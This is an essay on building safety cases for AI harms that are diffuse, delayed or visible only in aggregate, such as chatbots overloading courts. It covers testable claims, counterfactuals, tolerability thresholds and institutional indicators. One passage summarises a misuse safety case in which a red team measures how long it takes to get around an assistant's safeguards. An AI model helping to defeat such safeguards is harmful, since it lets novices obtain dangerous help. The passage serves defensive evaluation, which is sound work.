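# Safety arguments for harms that are diffuse, delayed and visible only in aggregate

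## What a safety case is, and which harms it handles badly

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that wants to build or run the system writes the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer judges it before the system goes into use. British nuclear sites have used safety cases since the 1960s, followed by offshore oil platforms, railways and, most recently, high-rise housing. Since about 2024, researchers, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have been working out what a safety case for a general-purpose AI model would look like.

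Safety cases were developed around fires, explosions and collisions, which happen at a specific place and time. Institutional erosion, a lasting decline in how well an institution serves its purpose, may not. A court system can become slower and less reliable over fifteen years without breaking down on any one day, and the press or a branch of science can decline in the same way. Specialists disagree about whether safety assessment should cover such harm at all, and much of the disagreement is about how the method works when it works well.

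### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a limit on the yearly probability of a given accident. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The argument consists of claims that evidence could support or refute, and reasons why the evidence offered is sufficient. It has to be about outcomes, so a developer who shows only that staff followed a standard, or ran the best available tests, has not yet made a safety case. Because the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

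*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. An onboard neural network detects fires in the satellite's images and sends their locations to a ground station, which alerts the authorities. Engineers identified two hazards. The emergency services may miss a real fire, or they may send crews to a nonexistent fire and have none left for a real one. The engineers derived numerical requirements from these hazards. The system must place a fire within 200 metres of its true location, report it within three hours of its start and recognise 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month.

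One claim in such a case might be that the network recognises at least 95 per cent of the active fires in images of a particular region. The evidence would be its score on images the engineers kept out of its training. The argument linking them has to explain why those images resemble the ones the satellite will take next year, and why missing one fire in twenty is acceptable. If every test image dates from summer, the claim may be unsupported for winter even though the score is correct. A good reviewer spends most of their time on weaknesses of this kind.

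### From hazard to tolerable risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and its severity. The work behind the argument follows a fairly standard sequence. Analysts describe the system and list its hazards. They estimate how likely each hazard is to end in an accident and how bad the accident would be, then remove the hazard if they can and reduce the risk if they cannot. British regulation asks for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A named owner then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. When an accident happens, investigators trace its cause and use what they find to update the list of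 hazards.

That last step produced the safety case. In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues date the nuclear industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965 and describe it as a move from prescriptive rules to goals: the regulator says what the operator must achieve, and the operator, who knows the plant better, works out how and makes the case. The operator still writes and owns the safety case, according to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Under site licences, operators must have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and must review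 it periodically, according to ONR guidance for inspectors.

Other industries also adopted the method after disasters. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that the operator of each installation be required to submit a safety case (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). High-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Barrell (1992), who ran Britain's offshore safety division, observed that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to the shortcomings of existing rules.

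Risk analysts learned to deal with accidents that have small, scattered causes. Windscale helped to inspire the American reactor study WASH-1400, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025). The study traced most of the risk to seemingly minor events such as small leaks, human error and faults with a common cause, rather than to the catastrophic failure of a reactor vessel. But in a reactor these small causes lead to one recognisable event, damage to the core, so an analyst can start from that event and reason backwards.

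It is uncertain how much safety cases contribute to safety. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted them because they seemed plausible, without firm evidence that they work. They add that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. This weakness came to light after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, and critics now see it in AI safety cases too.

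### Where the chain breaks

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people or organisations that each one's share is small. This makes it easy to miss at the first step, when hazards are listed. Suppose a chatbot makes it easy to draft court filings, and each additional filing takes a clerk ten minutes to handle. Ten minutes is too little to register on any scale of severity, so an analyst who reviews the chatbot's outputs one by one will correctly find nothing to record. But 600,000 additional filings a year would take 100,000 hours, roughly the working year of sixty clerks, and the analyst's list would not include that hazard.

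Delayed harm appears long after the exposure that caused it, so an analyst may be able to name the hazard but not estimate its likelihood. Engineers take probabilities from records of past failures or from tests, and both require observation for at least as long as the delay. If young lawyers stop reading judgments closely because a chatbot summarises them, any effect on the quality of judges may take twenty years to show, so a two-month trial before release cannot measure it. By the time a record of failures exists, the product that caused them will be off the market. Safety cases for buried nuclear waste cover far longer periods, but engineers can calculate how fast the waste decays.

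Aggregate-only harm shows in population figures but cannot be confirmed in any one case. The step that fails for this kind of harm is tracing its cause. Suppose judges decide 10,000 cases with the help of a drafting tool and 10,000 similar cases without it, and higher courts overturn 120 of the first group and 100 of the second. The relative risk, which is the rate of an outcome among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, is 1.2 per cent over 1.0 per cent, or 1.2. Chance alone could account for a gap of that size, so statisticians report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The usual 95 per cent interval here runs from about 0.92 to 1.56, so the tool could be slightly reducing reversals or raising them by about half.

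Ten times as many cases at the same rates would narrow the interval to between 1.10 and 1.30. That would be good evidence of harm if the two groups of cases are alike. The exposed group would then contain 1,200 overturned judgments, about 200 of which would have stood without the tool. But nobody could tell which 200, because an investigator who opened any one of the files would find an ordinary mistake of the kind judges have always made.

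For the same reason, the fourth step, learning from accidents, cannot begin. The Piper Alpha inquiry could start from a known platform, a date and a list of the dead. A rise in reversals from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent gives investigators no such starting point, and nobody will notice it unless someone has chosen to count reversals and compare the two groups. Delay adds to the problem, because people learn the lesson after they have made the decision it should have informed.

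These properties can occur separately, and it helps to know which are present. A bank that takes a cent too much from each of ten million accounts does diffuse harm, but the harm is immediate and any customer can confirm it from a statement. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears decades after exposure, but a doctor can usually identify the cause. A painkiller that raises the rate of heart attacks within weeks does grave and prompt harm to a small number of people, but the harm is visible only in aggregate because no doctor can tell which attacks the drug caused. The erosion of an institution can have all three properties at once, which makes it one of the hardest subjects for a safety case.

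### Why AI safety cases turned to dangerous capabilities

Most writing on AI safety cases is about catastrophes rather than diffuse harms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for its purposes as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Its simplest argument is that the systems are unable to cause one. To support this, testers list the ways a model could bring about a catastrophe, design easier tasks that any such attempt would require, and show that the model fails at them even after training aimed at those tasks. A developer can do all of this in a laboratory before release, and a failed task is a definite result.

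Company policy also encouraged a focus on catastrophic risks. Buhl and colleagues explain that they concentrate on these risks because AI companies' safety frameworks do. Companies use those frameworks to look for capabilities such as help with building weapons. In 2025, Habli and colleagues described the work on frontier models as concerned "almost exclusively" with large-scale risks from unacceptable capabilities. Still, Clymer and colleagues note that a safety case could cover harmful bias in other contexts, and Buhl and colleagues also leave room for other risks.

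The definitions would make the extension awkward, though. For Clymer and colleagues, a developer's AI systems cause a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely to occur without their direct involvement. If people in a country overload its courts using six competing chatbots, no developer has caused the harm by this test, because removing any one chatbot would send its users to the other five and the backlog would grow as before. Buhl and colleagues include serious disruption of the social and political order in their definition of catastrophic risk. But the objective in their sample case sets a limit, one in ten million per year, only on events that kill at least 1,000 people, so a country could lose its working courts without breaching it. Feakins and colleagues raise a related question when they ask whether an AI system's pursuit of a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the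 damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides.

### The case for keeping systemic harm out

Some safety engineers think the omission is right. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) accept in *Risk of What?* that AI safety must cover more than physical injury, but they would exclude systemic harms, by which they mean wide negative effects on communities and social structures, such as the erosion of democratic norms.

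Their first objection is practical. Safety engineering has established techniques for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, but systemic harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy as much as on any product. Tests of a model's outputs therefore cannot identify them. Fearnley and colleagues, who would have to sign such assessments, call the resulting challenges intractable for current methods. Delayed and aggregate-only harms create the same problems with estimating likelihood and establishing cause.

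The second objection is that if safety covers every bad social outcome, the term no longer distinguishes one kind of harm from another. Fearnley and colleagues cite the philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They also borrow a comparison from the journalist Reed Albergotti. The American agency for workplace safety protects workers from physical harm, and it would seem odd to make it responsible for discrimination and the retention of laid-off staff too. An assessor with such a wide remit would lack expertise in almost all of it.

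Fearnley and colleagues propose adding psychological harm, which they define broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers social media, sets a precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological". Psychologists have instruments for measuring distress, and the harm fits the diagrams engineers already use. Fearnley and colleagues sketch one with a chatbot's toxic output at the centre, its causes and preventive controls on the left, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the right. Social, political and economic harms would be left to a wider assessment of whether a system is ethical, which would include safety as one part.

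The practical objection is the stronger of the two, but the precedent is in tension with it. Much of what researchers know about social media and adolescent distress comes from comparing large groups, and Fearnley and colleagues say only that a rise in suicidal behaviour "may be partly attributed" to screen time. This is evidence of harm that is visible only in aggregate. If a safety assessment can use such evidence for depression, using it for courts is harder only in degree. Fearnley and colleagues also report that safety assessment in transport and energy now includes pollution and ecological damage, which are often diffuse and slow.

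The disagreement over what a safety case should cover is partly about labels. Three members of the same team, Habli, Ryan and McDermid, also worked on *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which places the safety argument under a broader ethical one. The broader argument includes the claim that deployment does not entrench existing inequalities. That claim needs evidence whether it is classed as safety or ethics.

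### The case for assessing accumulation

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the most direct reply. It uses "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because assessors prioritize vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Its example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who sampled the answers would pass every one. But over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story, learn which explanations the person accepts, and make the alternatives harder to consider.

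Li and colleagues give three causes for the neglect. The first is salience and observability, since a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, while a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no such record. The second is attribution. People bring their own troubles to a chatbot, so someone who grows lonelier while using it may be lonelier because of it, may use it because they are lonely, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a target and a scoring rule, but a study of users has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and its average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly. They argue that these problems make harm harder to detect, but are not evidence that it is absent.

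They conclude from this that finding no unacceptable answers in a sample does not support a claim that sustained use is safe. A reviewer could apply this rule immediately. They answer the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products by arguing that the evidence should be in proportion to the claim. A tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a permanent personal adviser.

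The rule holds whether or not the harm is real, which matters because the evidence of harm is thin. Li and colleagues present a position and hypotheses, and they are candid about the studies they cite. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot interaction had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so they could not tell whether the heavier use or the worse outcomes came first. Li and colleagues also focus on individual users. They discuss institutions mainly as places where many similar AI recommendations could reinforce a bias, and they give no worked case.

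*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) extends the argument from users to whole societies. Most writing on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, focuses on one decisive event. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until a shock they would once have absorbed causes a collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but together change the climate. In her scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights reinforce one another.

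If Kasirzadeh is right, learning from accidents could mislead. An inquiry after the collapse would find the trigger, because it happened at a specific time, and might recommend measures against the next one while the underlying weakness remained. However, the scenario is a thought experiment, which explains how a collapse could happen but doesn't show that it is likely. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how anyone would determine the critical threshold, which a safety case would need. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative. But they recorded what the papers describe without judging whether it is plausible, so the size of the literature doesn't settle the matter either.

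A legal version of the argument is older than either. Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) distinguishes harm to an individual, harm to a collective, which is the sum of harms to its members, and harm to society, which is a setback to an interest that everyone shares. If officials rely on an opaque system to decide cases, a person who receives a wrong decision suffers individual harm. People who never enter a courtroom are also harmed, because they depend on the integrity of the justice system. Legal enforcement mostly depends on an injured individual suing, but Smuha notes that victims may not know that a system harmed them, may be unable to prove it, or may have lost too little to justify the cost of a claim. Harm to society typically emerges late and from the repeated conduct of many organisations. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from the National Board of Trade Sweden, similarly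 concludes that EU rules do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

Smuha responds to the problem of method by turning to environmental law, which has already faced it because pollution can also be slow, cumulative and caused by many parties. European environmental law requires an impact assessment before a project goes ahead, funds a public agency to monitor the environment, and lets people challenge decisions without proving personal injury. Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but she points to existing indices that break it down into parts.

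This only partly answers Fearnley and colleagues. They wrote about the current methods of safety engineering, which don't include methods from environmental law, so both sides could be right. An environmental assessment also usually starts from a project with a site, and a chatbot that people use in every court in the country has no site. None of the work by Smuha, Kasirzadeh, or Li and colleagues traces a claim about one AI product to evidence that a reviewer could accept or reject.

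## Writing a claim that evidence could refute

"This product does not harm the courts" is too vague to test, because its author could answer any bad figure by saying that they meant some other kind of harm. A testable claim has six parts: product P, used in way U, will not worsen indicator I by more than margin M, compared with counterfactual C, within time T. For the chatbot that drafts court filings, it might read as follows:

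> Within three years of its release, this chatbot will not make the average wait for a small-claims hearing more than two weeks longer than it would be if the chatbot did not exist. This covers every version the company offers to the public and includes the chatbot's use for drafting claims.

If the chatbot adds five weeks, the claim is false, no matter how careful the company was. But if even one part of the claim is poorly chosen, the claim can look just as precise and have almost no chance of turning out false.

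### Choosing the parts

The narrowest product a claim can cover is a single version of a model. Test results apply exactly to that version, but developers replace versions within months, so nobody could check a three-year claim about one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company building on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. A claim about the whole product lasts longer, provided the author lists the changes that would require the argument to be reviewed, such as a new feature that files claims automatically.

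A claim about use can cover what the company intends or what people actually do. Limiting it to intended use makes sense if the operator can enforce the limit, as with an office tool that only authorised employees can open. But if a public chatbot's terms forbid legal drafting and a tenth of users do it anyway, a claim about permitted use could be true and still miss any harm the drafting causes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that decision-makers must look beyond intended uses, but they add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system.

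The indicator should be a figure that someone outside the company publishes and that could get worse. Finding one that tracks the health of an institution is itself difficult. The margin needs a unit as well as a size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 10 per cent rise in overturned judgments means ten more in a court system that overturns 100 a year and 1,000 more in one that overturns 10,000. Percentages are still useful for comparing courts of different sizes.

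Drug regulators want the margin set in advance because an author who sets it after seeing the data can make any result pass. A margin of two years would make the example claim nearly impossible to refute. Ruling out very small effects takes enormous samples, so the claim would be nearly impossible to support if the margin were one hour.

A claim with a short time limit can be tested sooner, but the test is uninformative if the limit is shorter than the delay before harm appears. If an effect on the quality of judges takes twenty years to appear, a one-year claim about that quality will almost certainly not be refuted. The author can still make a three-year claim about waiting times, as long as readers don't take it to cover the quality of judges as well.

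### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the product. It is easy to confuse with a baseline, which is the starting point for measuring change, such as the average wait in the year before release. Suppose the wait was 30 weeks before release and is 36 weeks three years later. If staff cuts alone would have raised it to 35, the chatbot added one week. If newly appointed judges would have brought it down to 26, the chatbot added ten. The before-and-after change is six weeks in both cases, which overstates the chatbot's effect in the first and understates it in the second.

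"Without the product" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify which other products exist. AI companies have to choose a starting point when they estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that starting point. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by the research organisation GovAI, lists several starting points in use or under discussion, including human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. Some companies now also compare their models with competitors' models, and their safety frameworks let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

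There is a good argument for counting competitors, because a claim about the effects of one company's decision should reflect whether this chatbot's users would simply move to a rival. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, uses the same reasoning to conclude that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

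This argument causes problems when every company uses it. Suppose each new chatbot lengthens waits by 2 per cent compared with the products already on sale, and the margin is 3 per cent. Every chatbot passes, but after twenty of them waits are 49 per cent longer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth, and Ziosi and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

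It makes sense to report two comparisons. The first estimates what would change if this company withdrew its product while competitors kept selling theirs. The second estimates the combined effect of all such products on the courts by comparing the present situation with one in which none were sold. Companies are still some way from reporting both. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI at all.

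### Five kinds of top-level claim

Once the six parts are in place, the author still has to give a reason to believe that the worsening will stay within the margin. There are five main reasons, and a real safety case may combine several.

**The contribution is negligible.** This is the easiest claim to support, because it may need no data on outcomes. If the chatbot produces at most 2,000 of the two million filings that courts receive each year, and its filings take no more work than others, it adds at most about 0.1 per cent to the load. Usage records showing 200,000 filings would refute this, as would evidence that each one takes a clerk far longer than usual. Authors can cheat by dividing the harm into small parts. A single filing is negligible, and a year's filings from one version of the model may be too, even though the total across years and versions is not.

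**The contribution is bounded.** The author accepts that there is an effect but argues that something limits its size. For example, a company might allow 20,000 accounts to draft two filings a month each, or 480,000 a year. If each filing takes a clerk ten minutes, that adds at most 80,000 hours of work a year. The evidence has to show that the limit holds when users try to get around it and that ten minutes is a pessimistic estimate. Evidence that people open several accounts could refute the claim. Authors may be tempted to present a limit on filings as a limit on waiting times without showing how one leads to the other.

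**The product is no worse than the realistic alternative.** One example is the requirement that the wildfire satellite raise no more false alarms than the current service. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing an AI system with the process it replaces when the right answers are delayed or unknowable. This is often the case with institutions.

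The evidence for a "no worse than" claim is a direct comparison, ideally a trial. The claim is refuted if the result is worse than the margin or if the author compared the system with the wrong alternative. For example, a chatbot may draft better court claims than people write unaided, but if most of its users would otherwise have filed nothing, the realistic alternative for the court is receiving no claims from those users. "No worse than" claims can also be too vague. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that such claims frequently gave no numerical threshold and did not establish whether the comparison system was itself safe.

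**Harm would be noticed and reversed in time.** This claim holds only if the total time needed to detect the harm, decide what to do and have the remedy work is less than the time the harm takes to exceed the margin. If courts publish figures six months late, the company needs two months to act, and the backlog stops growing a month after that, the total is nine months. The author then needs evidence that waits could not rise by two weeks in less than nine months.

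A reviewer could test detection by adding an artificial rise to past court data and seeing whether the monitoring team finds it. A miss would refute the claim, as would evidence that the damage continues after the product is withdrawn. Authors often promise monitoring without naming the figure that would trigger action or the person who must take it. They may also assume that withdrawing the product undoes the harm, which may be true of a backlog but not of lawyers' failure to learn to read judgments closely.

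**The institution can absorb the load.** Evidence for this claim has to come from the institution. Average spare capacity is a poor guide because waits grow faster as the institution gets closer to full capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. Raising u from 50 to 55 per cent lengthens the wait by 22 per cent, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent more than doubles it. Waits that climb at loads the author called manageable would refute the claim. The usual cheat is to count capacity that may not be available, either because other companies have counted the same idle clerks or because the argument depends on staff that the government has not agreed to hire.

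### Statements that only look like safety claims

"We assessed the risks and mitigated them" is a claim about process. Evidence that the company skipped the assessment would refute it, but the claim could be true even if the courts stopped functioning. Lee and colleagues give a typical form of the argument, which is that a system adheres to the company's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. The difficulty is all in the second premise, which is a claim about outcomes and needs evidence about them.

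Process claims have some value. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats established good practice as the starting point for a nuclear operator's argument, and for everyday hazards it may be enough. But those standards already reflect judgements about cost and risk, and engineers have long experience of how plants behave when operators follow them. Nobody has comparable experience of what happens to courts when chatbot companies follow their own frameworks. Process evidence is therefore most useful when it supports an outcome claim, for example by showing that the people who must withdraw a product have practised doing it.

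The claim "There is no evidence of harm" has a different weakness. It describes the state of the evidence, and it is most reliably true when nobody has looked. Lee and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company infers that a new model is safe because earlier versions had been used "safely" for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety tests. A year without visible incidents is some evidence that a boiler won't explode, but when harm is visible only in aggregate, a safe product and a harmful one would both produce such a year.

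Even a study can fail to settle whether a tool causes harm. In the smaller of the two earlier comparisons of judgments with and without a drafting tool, the company could truthfully report "no evidence of harm", although the data were consistent with reversals rising by about half. To turn that phrase into a safety claim, the company would have to state how large a worsening the study could have detected and show that the data rule out any worsening beyond the margin.

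### What carries over from a misuse safety case

The closest existing model for such an argument concerns deliberate misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer's top-level claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. This is a bounded claim, and the developer also promises timely correction.

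To support it, experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how long novices are willing to work on an attempt, and the chance of success after a given time, *p(t)*. If *f(t)* describes how the working times are distributed, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral is simply the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with the assistant and without it, then subtracts. With invented figures of ten attempts a year, damage of $1 billion each and an average chance of success that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the assistant adds $20 million of expected damage a year.

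The calculation treats the safeguards as a delay for novices seeking harmful answers. To measure the delay, the developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and records how long it takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The extra hours reduce what a novice can achieve before giving up. The developer continues testing after release and commits to correcting any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly fail, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make them all cautious.

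Much of this would work for the courts: setting a numerical threshold, subtracting what would have happened without the product, breaking the argument into smaller claims that each have their own evidence, and comparing response time with the speed of the harm. The red team would not work, because it stands in for people who want to do damage, and someone with a genuine grievance and a well-drafted legal claim has no safeguard to evade.

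The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts that do not affect one another. A drafting chatbot may do harm by increasing the number of filings, and each filing delays the others because the same clerks handle them all. The model's three months of warning depend on knowing how quickly risk rises after a failure, which nobody yet knows for the slow decline of an institution. Clymer and colleagues leave out arguments that society could become more resilient, so their example gives little guidance on arguing that an institution can absorb the load.

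### How much worsening is tolerable

Someone has to decide whether two extra weeks is a reasonable margin. The most developed British account of such decisions is *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for its benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly. Some risks are too high to tolerate whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and others are low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE sets the upper limit at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk, which is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. It sets the boundary of the broadly acceptable at 1 in a million a year.

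The legal duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" applies at every level. It is part of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, but the test of gross disproportion is older. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" requires an owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and to show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

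A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. ONR has no formula for "gross", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. Suppose a cap on filings would cost a chatbot company £4 million a year and spare courts and litigants £1 million worth of delay. The cap would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would have to adopt it if a regulator applied the factor of ten.

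This reasoning is easiest to accept when the same people gain and lose, as when a household runs a small risk from its own gas supply. With the chatbot, the company earns revenue and its users get their claims drafted, but some of the people who wait longer have never used it. The benefit to others doesn't show that these people are willing to live with the risk. Adding up gains and losses doesn't solve this, because a large enough gain for users could justify almost any delay for a tenant waiting to get a deposit back. HSE makes the same objection to relying on costs and benefits alone, and its upper limits are partly meant to guarantee everyone some protection.

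Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, within the range that HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were saving money on safety checks at the expense of their tenants, who were often young. Habli and colleagues address a similar concern in their ethical argument by including a claim that no group bears risk without benefit. For the courts, this means setting margins for particular groups as well as for the average, since an average rise of two weeks could consist of no change for most litigants and a ten-week rise for people facing eviction.

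Responsibility is also divided. When ONR judges whether an operator has done everything reasonably practicable, it counts only what that operator controls and considers effects across several operators separately. If six chatbots together overload the courts, each company could pass the test for its own product while the combined effect remained intolerable. There is no established numerical limit for that combined effect. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* includes repercussions for institutions such as Parliament among those concerns, but HSE's numerical limits cover only deaths. A company that proposes its own margin for the courts is choosing for people who have not been consulted, so a reviewer should ask who with authority over the courts has agreed to it.

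## Measuring whether an institution is getting weaker

Waiting times are easy to use in a claim because courts already record them, but a court could halve its waits by deciding cases carelessly. We need several indicators to judge an institution's health, and the choice of indicators can determine the conclusion. A recent debate among American law professors shows how hard it is to settle whether an institution is getting weaker before anyone has chosen the indicators.

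### Can AI weaken institutions by working well?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025, revised 2026), Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI degrades the rule of law, universities and the press. They think the damage comes from people using AI as its makers intend. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or journalism, rather than the courts and newspapers that put those norms into practice.

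Norms last because people learn them from colleagues, apply them to new cases and sometimes argue for changing them. Hartzog and Silbey think AI interferes with all of this. Staff who give skilled work to a machine lose the skill or never learn it, and experienced employees have nobody to teach. Decisions skip the stages where someone might have objected. In one example, a judge imposes an unusually long sentence and can explain it only by saying that the software calculated the best length. People who consult a machine instead of each other get less practice at handling disagreement and feel less attached to a common purpose. Hartzog and Silbey predict that institutions will become more rigid and less legitimate as the use of AI grows.

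Hartzog and Silbey argue that the institution loses whether AI is right or wrong, because staff become less skilled when it is right and somebody has to find and repair the mistakes when it is wrong. This may be true, but testing it would require measuring skill and repair work directly, not scoring the AI's accuracy. Hartzog and Silbey describe the research on lost skills as nascent. They also cite a survey of people whose colleagues had sent them "workslop", AI output that creates work for the recipient. Half came to see the sender as less capable and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. These opinions may be accurate, but they are not direct measurements of skill.

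Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints beside the original, he questions the baseline for the claim that AI destroys institutions. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, although they concede that real ones have been fragile for some time. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may be choosing between a flawed chatbot and no help at all. Perlman wants people to judge AI applications one at a time, and thinks some may ease problems that institutions already have.

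Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He thinks respect for hierarchy and institutional roles was fading long before chatbots arrived, so AI may be speeding up an existing decline.

Both sides could accept that a court with a drafting tool issues decisions faster, but they disagree about the tool's other effects. Suppose researchers follow 40 courts that adopt a tool and 40 similar courts that do not. Every year for five years, clerks in all 80 work through a set of files unaided. Senior lawyers, who do not know which courts use the tool, judge whether a sample of decisions gives reasons that the losing party could follow. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the adopting courts should fall behind on both measures, even where the tool is accurate, and heavier users should fall further behind. If Perlman is right, the results should vary with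 the task and how good the service was before the tool.

If all 80 courts declined at the same rate, the comparison would provide no evidence that the tool was responsible. But the comparison could miss damage to norms that all the courts share, the kind Hartzog and Silbey fear most. Perlman's position is also harder to refute, because almost any mixture of good and bad results would fit it.

### From a function to a set of indicators

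Measurement starts with a statement of what the institution is for. A local newspaper exists to tell residents what powerful people are doing, accurately and in time for them to act. Without that statement, an author will tend to choose whatever figures are available, such as circulation, which a newspaper could raise without keeping residents any better informed about powerful people.

The author then needs at least one indicator each for load, quality, independence and trust. Load is the amount of work arriving relative to the capacity to handle it, such as court filings per judge. Quality is how well the institution does the work. Independence is how far it can act without pressure from the people it is supposed to check. Trust is how much people rely on it. An institution can do well on some of these and fail on others. For example, a newspaper under a dictatorship may have plenty of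 reporters and loyal readers but little independence.

| | Local newspaper | Scientific journal | What could move the figure without a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Public meetings per reporter | Submissions per reviewer | New rules about what counts |
| Quality | Share of printed facts that survive an outside check | Share of results that other teams can reproduce | A shift to easier stories or safer studies |
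| Independence | Share of critical stories about advertisers that managers block | Share of editors' decisions that the publisher overrules | Fewer occasions on which anyone tries to interfere |
| Trust | Share of residents who believe what they read | Share of specialists who rely on its papers | National politics, or a scandal elsewhere |

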